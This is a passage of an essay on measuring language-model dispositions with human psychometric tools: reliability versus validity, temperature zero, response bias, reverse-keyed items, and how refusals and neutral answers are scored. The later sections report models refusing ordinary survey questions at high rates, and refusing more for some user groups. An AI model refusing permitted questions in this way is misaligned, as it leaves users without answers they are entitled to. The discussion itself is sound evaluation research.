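A change that removes random error sometimes also removes part of the disposition being measured. Test theorists noticed this in the 1940s, as *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) recounts. Harold Gulliksen wanted to maximize both a test's reliability and the variance of its scores. In 1945 he observed that the variance is largest when half of the population gets every item right and the other half gets every item wrong, a result no examiner would want.

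Ledyard Tucker analyzed the mechanism a year later. Suppose all items are equally difficult and perfectly reliable. Each person then passes either every item or none, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks, even if ability varies smoothly. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954 and called reliability a "paradoxical" property because validity does not always rise with it.

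The effect is easy to calculate for a test of 20 yes-or-no items. Assume that the disposition follows a normal distribution, that each item reflects the disposition plus noise of its own, and that respondents split evenly on every item. Making the items less noisy then has these results:

| Correlation between items | Reliability (Cronbach's alpha) | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
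| 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Validity rises with reliability at first, levels off and then falls. In the last row, 20 items provide no more information than one, because the score shows only which half of the range a respondent belongs to. Some noise in the items is useful because people with a stronger disposition then say "yes" to more of them, so the count captures differences in strength that a single item can't.

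The table also supports the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who warned in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954) that people often had a "greatly magnified" idea of how much the paradox occurred in real achievement and aptitude tests. In the table, validity starts to fall only once the items correlate at more than about 0.4, and the loss is small until the correlation is much higher. Lord also argued that the usual correlation coefficient was the wrong tool for discussing the paradox. With a coefficient that allows for curved relationships, the region in which validity falls becomes smaller, though it doesn't disappear. Tucker drew a cautious practical lesson, which Engelhard quotes in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*: "It is safer for the reliabilities to be too high."

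Lord preferred to ask how well a test discriminates for a particular decision. If an evaluator only needs to know whether a model falls above or below a threshold, a test that splits models into two groups at that threshold is the right one. The test becomes a problem when the evaluator reads its result as a measure of how far above or below the threshold the model is.

### Temperature zero

People rarely answer without noise, which is one reason the paradox had limited practical importance for ordinary tests. With a language model, an evaluator can remove most of the noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always produces the most likely next word. It then chooses an option every time, whether it would normally choose that option 60% or 95% of the time. Two models with quite different preferences therefore give the same answer to that question, while models at 49% and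 51% give opposite answers. A varied test can still produce graded scores, because models cross the halfway point on different questions, but the answer to each question no longer shows how strong the model's preference was.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how this rounding changes an average score. In its example, a model takes a true/false test, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. With normal sampling, its expected score is the average chance, 2/3. At temperature zero, it correctly answers every question where its chance of being right is above 1/2, which is three quarters of them. The score rises from 67% to 75% although the model is the same. Rerunning the test gives 75% again, so the score's stability doesn't reveal the bias.

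Miller's example is about ability, but the arithmetic is the same if a point means choosing the individualist option. A mild overall leaning toward individualism would then look stronger than it is.

The gain in precision is also smaller than it seems. In the same example, rounding increases the variance between question scores about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. If a test's 100 questions are a random sample of those the evaluator could have asked, the average score then has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. One ordinary sample per question gives 4.7 points, and averaging many samples brings it down to almost 1.9. In Miller's other example, the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average score is then unbiased, but the variance at temperature zero is 1/4, the same as with one ordinary sample. Temperature zero moves the randomness from the answers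 to the choice of questions, and rerunning the same test can't reduce it there.

Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. He recommends averaging several samples per question instead. In his second example, this cuts the variance by a third with two samples, by half with four and by five ninths with six. If the model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can instead use the probability it assigns to each answer, which eliminates the sampling noise and preserves how strongly the model prefers one answer over another.

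Experiments with value surveys suggest that the choice matters in practice. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models from the Llama, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen families. He compared ordinary sampling with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word and so has the same effect as temperature zero. He tested each model both with score-only answers and with reasoning before the answer. In all eight combinations, greedy answers were further than sampled answers from the average answers of Americans.

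The difference was largest for Mistral with reasoning. Its mean squared distance from the American averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. For comparison, the distance between Germany and Iran was 0.069. Depending on the decoding method, an evaluator could have described the same model as close to American opinion or very far from it.

Closeness to a population is not a test of validity, since a model's values need not match those of Americans. If Libovický averaged the samples before making the comparison, some of the difference would come from the averaging itself, because averages tend toward the middle of a scale. But the results show that the single most likely answer can differ greatly from the answers a model usually gives. Libovický recommends dozens of samples per question.

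### Asking the same thing many times

Evaluators can also raise consistency through their choice of items. Clark and Watson (1995), in *Constructing Validity*, note that writing several versions of one item is an easy way to make a questionnaire highly reliable. Their example combines "I often feel uncomfortable at parties" with two statements about feeling uneasy or anxious at large social events. Almost everyone will agree with all three or with none, so the second and third add very little information.

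Redundant items also narrow what a test measures. Clark and Watson imagine two scales meant to measure negative emotion in general. One has items about feeling scared, angry, guilty, sad and scornful, and the other has items about feeling scared, fearful, anxious, worried and nervous. The second is more internally consistent but mostly measures fear.

A more consistent set of items can be much less valid. Suppose 20% of the variance in each item comes from the broad disposition, 30% from the item's own topic and 50% from random error. Ten items on ten different topics have an alpha of 0.71 and a validity of 0.85, because the topics largely cancel out in the average. Ten rewordings of one item share a topic, which doesn't cancel out, so alpha rises to 0.91 and validity drops to 0.60. Format variance has the same effect, because it also recurs in every item and is unrelated to the broad disposition.

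The psychologist Raymond Cattell called such clusters "bloated specifics", meaning narrow topics that look like major traits because a test has so many items about them. *Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* describes a case from research on personality problems. Earlier analyses had suggested that disturbances in the sense of self lie outside the five broad traits that psychologists commonly use. Three studies with 1,553 participants found the same pattern, but they measured these disturbances with 15 scales, and including that many closely related scales can be enough to create a separate factor. An evaluator who has a language model write hundreds of items about one value runs a similar risk, because the items may differ more in wording than in substance.

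Alpha is a poor safeguard because it rises with the number of items as well as with their correlations. Clark and Watson cite an artificial test with two unrelated groups of nine items, which has an alpha of .85 even though it measures two separate things. They advise developers to aim for an alpha of at least .80 and then stop trying to raise it much further, and to keep almost all correlations between items from .15 to .50. In the 20-item calculation above, validity peaks within this range.

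The case against redundancy is even stronger when the goal is to predict an outcome. Slides from the Personality Project (2024), a website on personality research, report that broad tests can predict better than narrow, consistent ones. The reason is partly arithmetic. If 20 items each correlate at .10 with an outcome, their sum correlates with it at .26 when the items correlate at .10 with each other, but at only .17 when they correlate at .30 with each other.

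### Which kind of reliability predicts validity?

Studies of people may help to show whether some forms of consistency are more informative than others. In 2011, Robert McCrae and three colleagues examined the 30 narrow traits in a widely used personality inventory, the NEO-PI-R. For each trait's scale, they compared internal consistency with retest reliability, which is how closely people's scores match when they take the test again. Their signs of validity were the trait's stability over years, its heritability and the agreement between different observers. Scales with higher retest reliability did better on all three, but internal consistency did not predict any of them.

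McCrae and Mõttus explain this by what each item measures on its own. The scale for angry hostility has one item about bitterness and another about a quick temper. Both reflect the same trait, but a person can be bitter without being quick-tempered. Studies of twins in Germany found that most of these finer differences, which McCrae and Mõttus call nuances, were stable, partly heritable and visible to other people. Internal consistency leaves out whatever is specific to one item, while retest reliability includes it. McCrae and Mõttus therefore recommend one item for each nuance, because near-duplicates give some nuances too much weight.

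The reply *Internal consistency* (2013) makes two objections. Researchers sometimes want to measure temporary states, such as a patient's mood during therapy, and a test selected for stability over time may miss real change. Journals also often reject studies whose measures have low internal consistency, so the published literature contains few examples of how badly such measures perform. The second objection is a good reason not to treat internal consistency as worthless, but it doesn't justify maximizing it.

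The finding also doesn't transfer directly to language models. A person who retakes a test after a week has forgotten many of the answers and may be in a different mood, so matching scores are informative. A model that answers the same prompt again at temperature zero repeats itself almost by construction. For people and models alike, both kinds of reliability include systematic error. McCrae and Mõttus note that longer scales don't remove a respondent's bias, and that attempts to measure and subtract the tendency to give flattering answers have had little success. They conclude that the only practical improvement may be to combine information from two or more sources.

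## Does high internal consistency show a trait or a habit of answering?

A high Cronbach's alpha can come from format variance as well as from a trait. For example, if some models tend to pick high numbers on every rating scale and others tend to pick low ones, the items will correlate even if all the models have the same trait level. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimated how much each contributes.

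The researchers gave 56 instruction-tuned models 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, for which they had answers from 20,993 people. The other 24, which 1,507 people had completed, measure attitudes to risk through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

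### Separating the trait from the habit

The method depends on *reverse-keyed items*, where agreement indicates less of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but a respondent who favors high numbers agrees with both. Lottery choices work the same way if the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B. A risk-seeker picks whichever letter is the risky option, while a respondent with a habit of picking B picks B either way.

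Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as a sum:

answer = midpoint + k × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

Here k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias is the respondent's tendency toward one end of the scale, or one labeled option, whatever the item says. The trait pushes the two kinds of item in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction, so the average answers are enough to estimate both:

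trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) ÷ 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) ÷ 2 − midpoint

If a model averages 4 out of 5 on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed neuroticism items, on a scale that starts at 1, its trait estimate is 3 + (4 − 4) ÷ 2 = 3, the midpoint, and its bias is (4 + 4) ÷ 2 − 3 = +1. The model would look neurotic on a test with only forward-keyed items, where it would score 4, but calm on a test with only reverse-keyed items, where it would score 2 because the evaluator flips the answers before scoring. A respondent who averages 4 on forward-keyed items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones has a trait estimate of 4 and no bias, and would score 4 on either test.

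### Models and people differ in opposite ways

When respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the two correlate negatively. When they differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive. Meyer and colleagues found negative correlations in people and positive ones in models for all five traits:

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models with varied answers | 20,993 people |
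|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same number to all 300 items.

With enough items for the noise to average out, the correlation also gives the share of the repeatable differences that comes from bias:

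share from bias = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

This share is 81–90% for the models, depending on the trait, and 9–16% for people. Without the five models that never varied their answers, the models' share would still be about 78–87%.

These are shares of the differences between models, so they leave out any trait that all models have to the same degree. The differences may also be small. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five test to 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92.

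### What happens when evaluators select by alpha

After the evaluator flips the reverse-keyed answers, a forward-keyed item reflects the trait plus the bias, and a reverse-keyed item reflects the trait minus the bias. If a fraction p of the items is reverse-keyed, a respondent's expected score is therefore:

score = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias

The bias enters the score in full, as format variance, when an instrument has no reverse-keyed items, and it cancels out when half the items are reversed. The 29 instruments covered this whole range, so Meyer and colleagues could check how internal consistency changed with the share of reversed items.

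The models' internal consistency depended almost entirely on the proportion of reverse-keyed items in a test. Across instruments, that proportion had a correlation of −0.95 with the average correlation between items. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would consider good or excellent. On balanced tests, the average correlation between items was near zero and alpha could be negative, down to −0.52 on one behavioral task. In people, the correlation with the proportion of reverse-keyed items was only −0.41. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on one-directional tests and more consistent on balanced ones.

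A hypothetical ten-item test shows what this means for validity. Suppose the trait accounts for 10% of the variance in each answer, bias for 50% and noise for 40%, so that bias makes up 83% of the repeatable differences, within the range that Meyer and colleagues estimated. Reversing more of the items then has these effects:

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Alpha | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
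| 1 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.85 |

An evaluator who chose the version with the highest alpha would choose the least valid one. Editing a test to raise alpha is just as risky. Statistical software commonly lists what alpha would be without each item, and developers drop the items that lower it. In the version with three reverse-keyed items, they would drop those three, which would raise alpha from 0.61 to 0.91 but cut validity from 0.67 to 0.39.

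The last row also shows that a low alpha on a balanced test doesn't make the score worthless. Bias lowers the correlations between the flipped items and the others, which lowers alpha even though bias no longer affects the total. Meyer and colleagues write that reliability vanishes on fully balanced tests, but in the last row, 71% of the variance in the total score comes from the trait. Bias lowers alpha less as a test gets longer. With the IPIP-NEO-300's 60 items per trait, the effect would almost disappear, so an average correlation near zero would then mean that the trait contributed very little. In either case, the split into trait and bias is better evidence than alpha.

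### Does the result survive other explanations?

Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", and language models sometimes mishandle negation. A model that overlooked the "not" would agree with both forward- and reverse-keyed items and appear biased. Meyer and colleagues therefore recalculated the forward–reverse correlations using only reverse-keyed items without negation. The correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08, so negation can't explain the result.

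They also varied the prompting. Models saw each item alone or after the earlier ones, and the options appeared in the usual or the reverse order. Their answers were either generated or read from their output probabilities. In all ten conditions, the correlation between reverse keying and internal consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed the correlation by at most 0.09. In one task, however, the position of the risky option coincided with whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a change in choices might reflect a real difference in attitude.

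The result is less certain for the most capable models. Among the 46 open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were clearly less biased. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their forward–reverse correlations were positive but weaker than those of the open-weight models. Ten models are too few for a firm estimate, and the 81–90% figure mostly describes open-weight models, many of them small.

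Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average human profile, and by that standard the proprietary models do worse. Their mean bias across personality and risk instruments was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.09 for the average human profile. Meyer and colleagues prefer this comparison because averaging removes the noise in individual people's answers. But averaging also cancels out real biases in opposite directions, which makes people look less biased than they are.

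### Not always a habit of saying yes

In an early study of this problem, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that three models leaned toward agreement. They gave the models a 50-item personality test, flipped the scores on reverse-keyed items, and subtracted the average of those scores from the average on forward-keyed items. The difference, which is twice the bias as Meyer and colleagues define it, was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Among about a million people, the average difference was close to zero, and GPT-4's was higher than that of 89% of them.

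Some of the 56 models in the newer study favored high answers and others low ones, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that training models to please users explains the pattern. Each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and tasks. That stability is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the profiles are artifacts of the instrument and "not properties of the models themselves", because a lasting tendency to choose high numbers is a property of a model, even if it isn't the one the test is meant to measure.

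Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found a shift toward "no" rather than "yes". He asked five models to classify legal texts, first by choosing between two named answers, such as "valid" and "void", and then by answering a yes/no question, such as whether the clause was valid. In English, all five models rejected the first answer 31% to 203% more often in the yes/no format. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

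A tendency to reject whatever statement the question contains would explain Braun's English results better than his own conclusion, that models lean toward the word "no" even when it expresses agreement. When asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a consistent model should say "no" as often as it had chosen "valid" before. All five models said it less often. GPT-4o, for example, had picked the first answer 2,129 times but gave the equivalent "no" only 1,476 times. Either way, evaluators can't apply a standard correction that assumes every model shares the human habit of agreeing.

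### The case for the MMPI

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) treat high internal consistency as support for using a human test on models. Their test was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), 567 true-or-false statements that clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorders. They showed each model a statement and a short description of a person, such as a vegetarian who likes swimming. In most runs, they added a sentence that strengthened or weakened one trait.

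Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models, and they offer three kinds of evidence. First, in large instruction-tuned models from the Qwen-2 and Llama 3 families, sentences meant to raise a trait strongly moved the score in the right direction 98% to 100% of the time. Second, alpha was around 0.8 for most models, similar to people's. Third, the MMPI's built-in checks on careless or one-sided answering seemed to work. One flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96% of the time. Another flagged models that contradicted themselves, which also tended to have lower alphas.

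This can be reconciled with the findings of Meyer and colleagues because the two studies define a respondent differently. In *MindShift*, the respondents behind each alpha appear to be the characters that one model played. If that model has a fixed bias, it shifts all the characters' answers by roughly the same amount, which adds almost nothing to the differences between them. Alpha can therefore be high even when bias contributes nothing to it. But alpha then measures how coherently the model plays the characters in its prompts, some of which state the trait outright. A model could do this very well without having any particular personality when no prompt assigns it one.

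Bias matters again when an evaluator compares models, and the *MindShift* scores contain signs of it. The scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, across the models and characters tested. Without the added trait sentences, Falcon-7B Instruct scored between 57 and 64 on 13 of the 15 scales for problems such as anxiety and anger, but only 38 and 36 on the scales for lying and defensiveness. Llama-2-7B Chat showed nearly the opposite pattern, scoring 35 to 44 on 14 of the 15 problem scales, and 67 and 64 on the scales for lying and defensiveness.

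On most of the MMPI's problem scales, the answer that adds a point is usually "true", while on the lying and defensiveness scales it is nearly always "false". A habit of answering "true" would produce Falcon's profile, and a habit of answering "false" would produce Llama's. Llama's answers might instead describe a person without problems. The health concerns scale helps to tell these explanations apart because most of its items add a point for "false". On that scale, Llama scored 54 and Falcon 43, reversing their order. This fits a habit better than a healthy self-description, although two models are too few to be sure.

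The check that caught Falcon might not catch a milder bias toward one answer. A model that answers "true" to 65% of the statements, when its characters warrant 50%, could pass as a valid respondent and still look more troubled than other models.

### Scales that should differ but don't

Alpha can also be misleadingly high for reasons other than bias toward one end of a scale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, audited 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents. First, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about job performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change, divided into 12 subscales. Each model then answered as 100 of these employees, based on each person's profile, which included details such as age, education and role.

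Alpha was higher in the models than in people for 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, typically by about 0.05. But the models' answers often didn't distinguish one subscale from another. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the correlations between items from two different subscales with those between items from the same subscale. Researchers usually conclude that two subscales can't be told apart if this ratio reaches 0.85. An average of 67% of the pairs reached that threshold in the models, compared with only 4 of 12 in people.

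They suggest that a model may read a profile, form one general impression such as "hardworking", and answer every related question to match. This would make each subscale more consistent and blur the differences between subscales. They also attribute the high alphas to the models' narrow range of answers. That explanation is weaker, because moving every answer toward the middle by the same factor leaves all correlations, and therefore alpha, unchanged.

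Repeatability was no better a guide to quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were among the most reproducible when profiles were repeated, with a coefficient of 0.93, but it had the lowest overall similarity to the human data of all 37 models. Qwen3.5-397B had a coefficient of only 0.60, yet it ranked sixth in similarity and was the only model that confused no more pairs of subscales than people did.

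The audit is also evidence against a large directional bias in newer models. On the two questionnaires with both forward- and reverse-keyed items, the models' average tendency to agree was only 0.24 human standard deviations above the human average. Individual models ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked, the correlation between the two kinds of item was negative, as it should be. The correlation is weaker evidence than the small shift in the average, because a fixed bias would affect all of a model's characters equally and leave the correlation unchanged. Larger models, detailed profiles and presenting all 68 questions at once may each have helped. It is unclear whether the same models would do as well when answering as themselves.

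### The price of reversing items

Reverse-keyed items also have drawbacks, at least with people. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, studied a fatigue questionnaire completed by 700 patients with bowel disease. Half of its 20 items were about being tired and half about being fit. Pairs of items with nearly the same content but opposite wording should have correlated more strongly than pairs worded in the same direction with slightly different content, but they did not consistently do so. On some of the opposite pairs, almost 10% of patients gave answers that were hard to reconcile. Van Sonderen and colleagues blame inattention and confusion, and recommend ten items worded in one direction.

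They argue, correctly, that reversed items don't stop anyone from agreeing with everything, but they concede that without such items, nobody can distinguish a person who agrees out of habit from one who really does agree. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* makes a similar point about the extra dimensions that often appear when a scale mixes both kinds of item. Leaving out the reversed items only hides the question of whether the scale measures one thing. For people, whose differences on the IPIP-NEO-300 come mostly from the trait, the confusion that reversed items add may do more harm than the bias they expose. Bias accounts for a larger share of the differences among the 56 models, so the case for including reversed items is much stronger there.

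### Unsuitable questions or no disposition?

Many items in human tests only make sense for someone with a body or a social life. A language model doesn't go to parties, so it has little basis for rating "I like to go to parties." Meyer and colleagues still required one of the permitted answers, and their software prevented the open-weight models from producing anything else. When an item has no sensible answer, a model may follow a habit of choosing high or low numbers. Zierahn and colleagues found that the original human items did not describe models adequately, while items adapted for models could. However, differences between models remained small even on the test they judged most suitable, so better wording may not be enough.

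In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate words instead of answering questions about themselves. The models gave 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words on qualities such as morality, emotional tone and association with gender. Because every model rated the same words repeatedly, the researchers could separate a model's general tendency to rate high or low from its reactions to particular words.

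Those particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's deviations on one quality were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other qualities than from other models' deviations. So models can have a strong response bias and still differ in stable ways that depend on content. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether a model that rates words unusually also gives unusual advice or makes unusual decisions.

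## When do refusals and default answers pass for stable dispositions?

A model that declines every question about abortion gives perfectly stable answers, as does one that replies "it depends" to every dilemma or "yes" to every proposal. Such replies may reflect a policy about the subject, or they may be defaults that have little to do with the question. An evaluator can't tell which from stability alone, and whether the reply counts as a stance at all often depends on the evaluator's scoring rule.

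### Three ways to score a refusal

An evaluator can drop refusals, code them as neutral (as CDEval does with unclear replies) or keep them as a separate answer. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, used all three approaches in one benchmark. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, a survey on 20 topics and asked every question five times. Answers on two-sided topics are scored from −1 (strongly for one side) to 1 (strongly for the other), and every question also offers the option "Refused".

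What they call reliability is stability over the five repeats:

reliability of a question = 1 − (average distance between pairs of answers ÷ 2)

A refusal has no natural place on the line from −1 to 1, so Kour and colleagues put it 0.5 units from the neutral point, at a right angle to the line. A refusal is then about 1.12 units from either extreme, while the two extremes are 2 units apart.

Two invented models show how much the rule matters. One refuses all five times. The other refuses three times and strongly agrees twice.

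| Scoring rule | Always refuses: reliability | Always refuses: stance | Refuses three times: reliability | Refuses three times: stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop refusals | undefined | undefined | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Code as neutral | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Keep as a separate answer | 1.00 | none, 100% refused | 0.66 | 1.0, 60% refused |

Dropping refusals makes the second model look like a firm and perfectly stable supporter, and coding them as neutral makes the first look like a perfectly stable moderate. If refusals are coded as a separate point, constant refusal still looks just as stable, as it should, but the evaluator won't mistake it for a middle position.

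Kour and colleagues give refusals a separate point only when they measure reliability. Their index of non-neutrality and their measure of the distance between two models both count a refusal as 0. A model that always refused would score 1 for reliability and 0 for non-neutrality, better than all ten models on both. The distance measure also wouldn't distinguish it from a model that always chose "neutral". That partly suits their purpose, since they think a business application should usually avoid taking sides. But a customer may still care whether the model gives a balanced answer or refuses to answer.

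Their results for GPT-4 Turbo show how much the choice of rule can change a real model's score. On abortion, it averaged −1.00, the most strongly pro-choice score of the ten models, but that average covered only 9% of its responses. The model gave no invalid replies, so the other 91% must have been refusals. Counting them as 0 changes the average to −0.09 and makes GPT-4 Turbo the most neutral model instead of the most extreme.

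Scoring refusals as 0 also complicates a finding about reasoning. When Kour and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, GPT-4o's non-neutrality rose from 0.45 to 0.64 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.43 to 0.57, but both models also refused much less often. At least some of the rise probably comes from answers replacing refusals, so it doesn't show that reasoning made existing opinions stronger. The prompt also invited refusals by telling models to select the refusal option if they declined and by including a refusal as one of its two worked examples.

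### What refusals can hide

Dropping refusals distorts results most when a model refuses some subjects or users more than others. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) had three small models respond to scenarios about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about things like renting a room to the person, and another asked what action to take. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones in the first set, and 58 and 33, respectively, in the second. The other two models never refused.

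An audit that filters out refusals before looking for bias would miss this difference. Putting the refusals back didn't help, because the usual measures score the wording of one reply at a time and "I can't assist with that request" contains nothing offensive. On a lexicon of biased terms, including the refusals lowered the first set's scores for North Koreans from 2.16 to 1.95 times those for Americans, so the group that the model refused more often looked better treated than before. A second lexicon did show a gap, but only because it listed the word "can" and the software had split "can't" in two.

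Even counting refusals is error-prone. Twenty of Llama's refusals to North Korean prompts used a curly apostrophe in "can't". A filter that matched only the straight one would have counted them as answers and reduced the ratio between the groups in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside bias scores for the completed answers. They also suggest a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer.

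Refusals can depend on the user as well as the subject. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most of them, the user revealed an opinion through small talk, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. He counted a reply as a refusal if it gave no view of its own, even if it described both sides at length. This definition is broader than usual, and a narrower one would give lower refusal rates.

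On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, while the other five systems refused 76% to 100% of the time. When Timoneda rescored refusals at the midpoint of his 0–10 scale, systems that mostly refused looked moderate. DeepSeek V4 Flash was among them, but when it did take a position, its average ranged from 0.09 with strongly conservative users to 8.21 with users at the other end of the political spectrum.

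Claude Opus 4.8 refused every time when users revealed nothing about themselves. An evaluator who only repeated the question in that form would have recorded a stable refusal. But the model took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users, while refusing 97% of the time with everyone else. Getting the same refusal on every repetition is therefore weak evidence that the model will also refuse in an ordinary conversation.

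### "It depends"

Many value tests don't allow a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when tests do allow one. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority in general. They compared these *stated* preferences with *revealed* ones, which they inferred from the actions the models chose in 3,000 written dilemmas. In the expanded version of each task, a model could also answer that the two options were equal or that the choice depended on the situation.

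In the stated task, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues excluded all such answers, ranked the 16 values by the remaining choices and correlated the two rankings:

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
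| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

They conclude that the neutral options filter out weak preferences in the stated task, so the ranking is based on strong ones. Under the second protocol, more capable models also had higher correlations (0.58 across the 16 models with a capability score), which was not the case under the other two. Under the third protocol, many models gave decisive answers to so few dilemmas that there was little left to rank.

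That explanation is plausible, but the rankings rest on very different amounts of data. The stated task has 240 ordered pairs of values in five wordings, or 1,200 questions. A model that is neutral half the time makes 600 choices between values, while one that is neutral 98% of the time makes 24, so each value appears in about three. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, so the comparison omits the models with the most consistent answers.

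The position of the neutral options may also have affected the results. "Equal" was always option C and "depends" always option D, so a tendency to pick late letters would look like indecision. Mahajan and colleagues argue that their stable rankings show "genuine model propensities", but with the randomness switched off, a tendency to pick D would be just as stable.

### Is "no opinion" an opinion?

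Survey researchers have long argued over neutral options, and many thought that a "no opinion" option spares people without a view from inventing one. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested this against the possibility that the option encourages people to *satisfice*, or settle for an acceptable answer without doing the work of forming a view. In nine experiments within three household surveys, people with the least education were the most likely to choose it. Offering the option also reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest, and many survey organizations now leave it out.

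Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, found that people rarely withheld an opinion unless they were offered "don't know" as an answer. They asked 4,810 Americans about eight policies and offered a random half of them "don't know". That half gave no opinion 15% of the time. The other half could skip questions but did so in only 10 of 19,240 cases. On the estate tax, 38.5% of those offered "don't know" chose it or skipped the question, and those who did answer were more confident than people who weren't offered it.

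When people who knew little about politics had to take a side on the estate tax, they split almost evenly, as they would if they were guessing. With "don't know" available, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. But three of the eight questions didn't show this pattern, and across the whole sample the option changed the balance of opinion by a statistically insignificant one point. "Don't know" seems to be a sincere answer mainly on obscure issues and among less informed people, and elsewhere to be more often a way to avoid thinking about the question.

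An evaluator of language models can therefore read "it depends" as either a hidden preference or the lack of one. Mahajan and colleagues cite Krosnick's earlier work to support excluding neutral answers. But if the satisficing account applied to models, those answers would conceal preferences, and excluding them would discard evidence about values the model does rank. Language models don't get tired of a questionnaire, so the human explanation can't apply to them directly, but training that rewards noncommittal replies to anything that sounds controversial could have a similar effect. Forced choice is one proposed remedy for such hedging, but it can also produce a guess where there is no preference, as in the estate tax example.

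### Six hundred votes for clean water

A default of "yes" can be harder to notice than a refusal because it looks like an opinion. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, detected one with methods from stated-preference economics, which estimates the value of things nobody buys, such as a clean river. These economists also have no true value to compare survey answers with, so they check whether the answers change when they should, for example when the price goes up.

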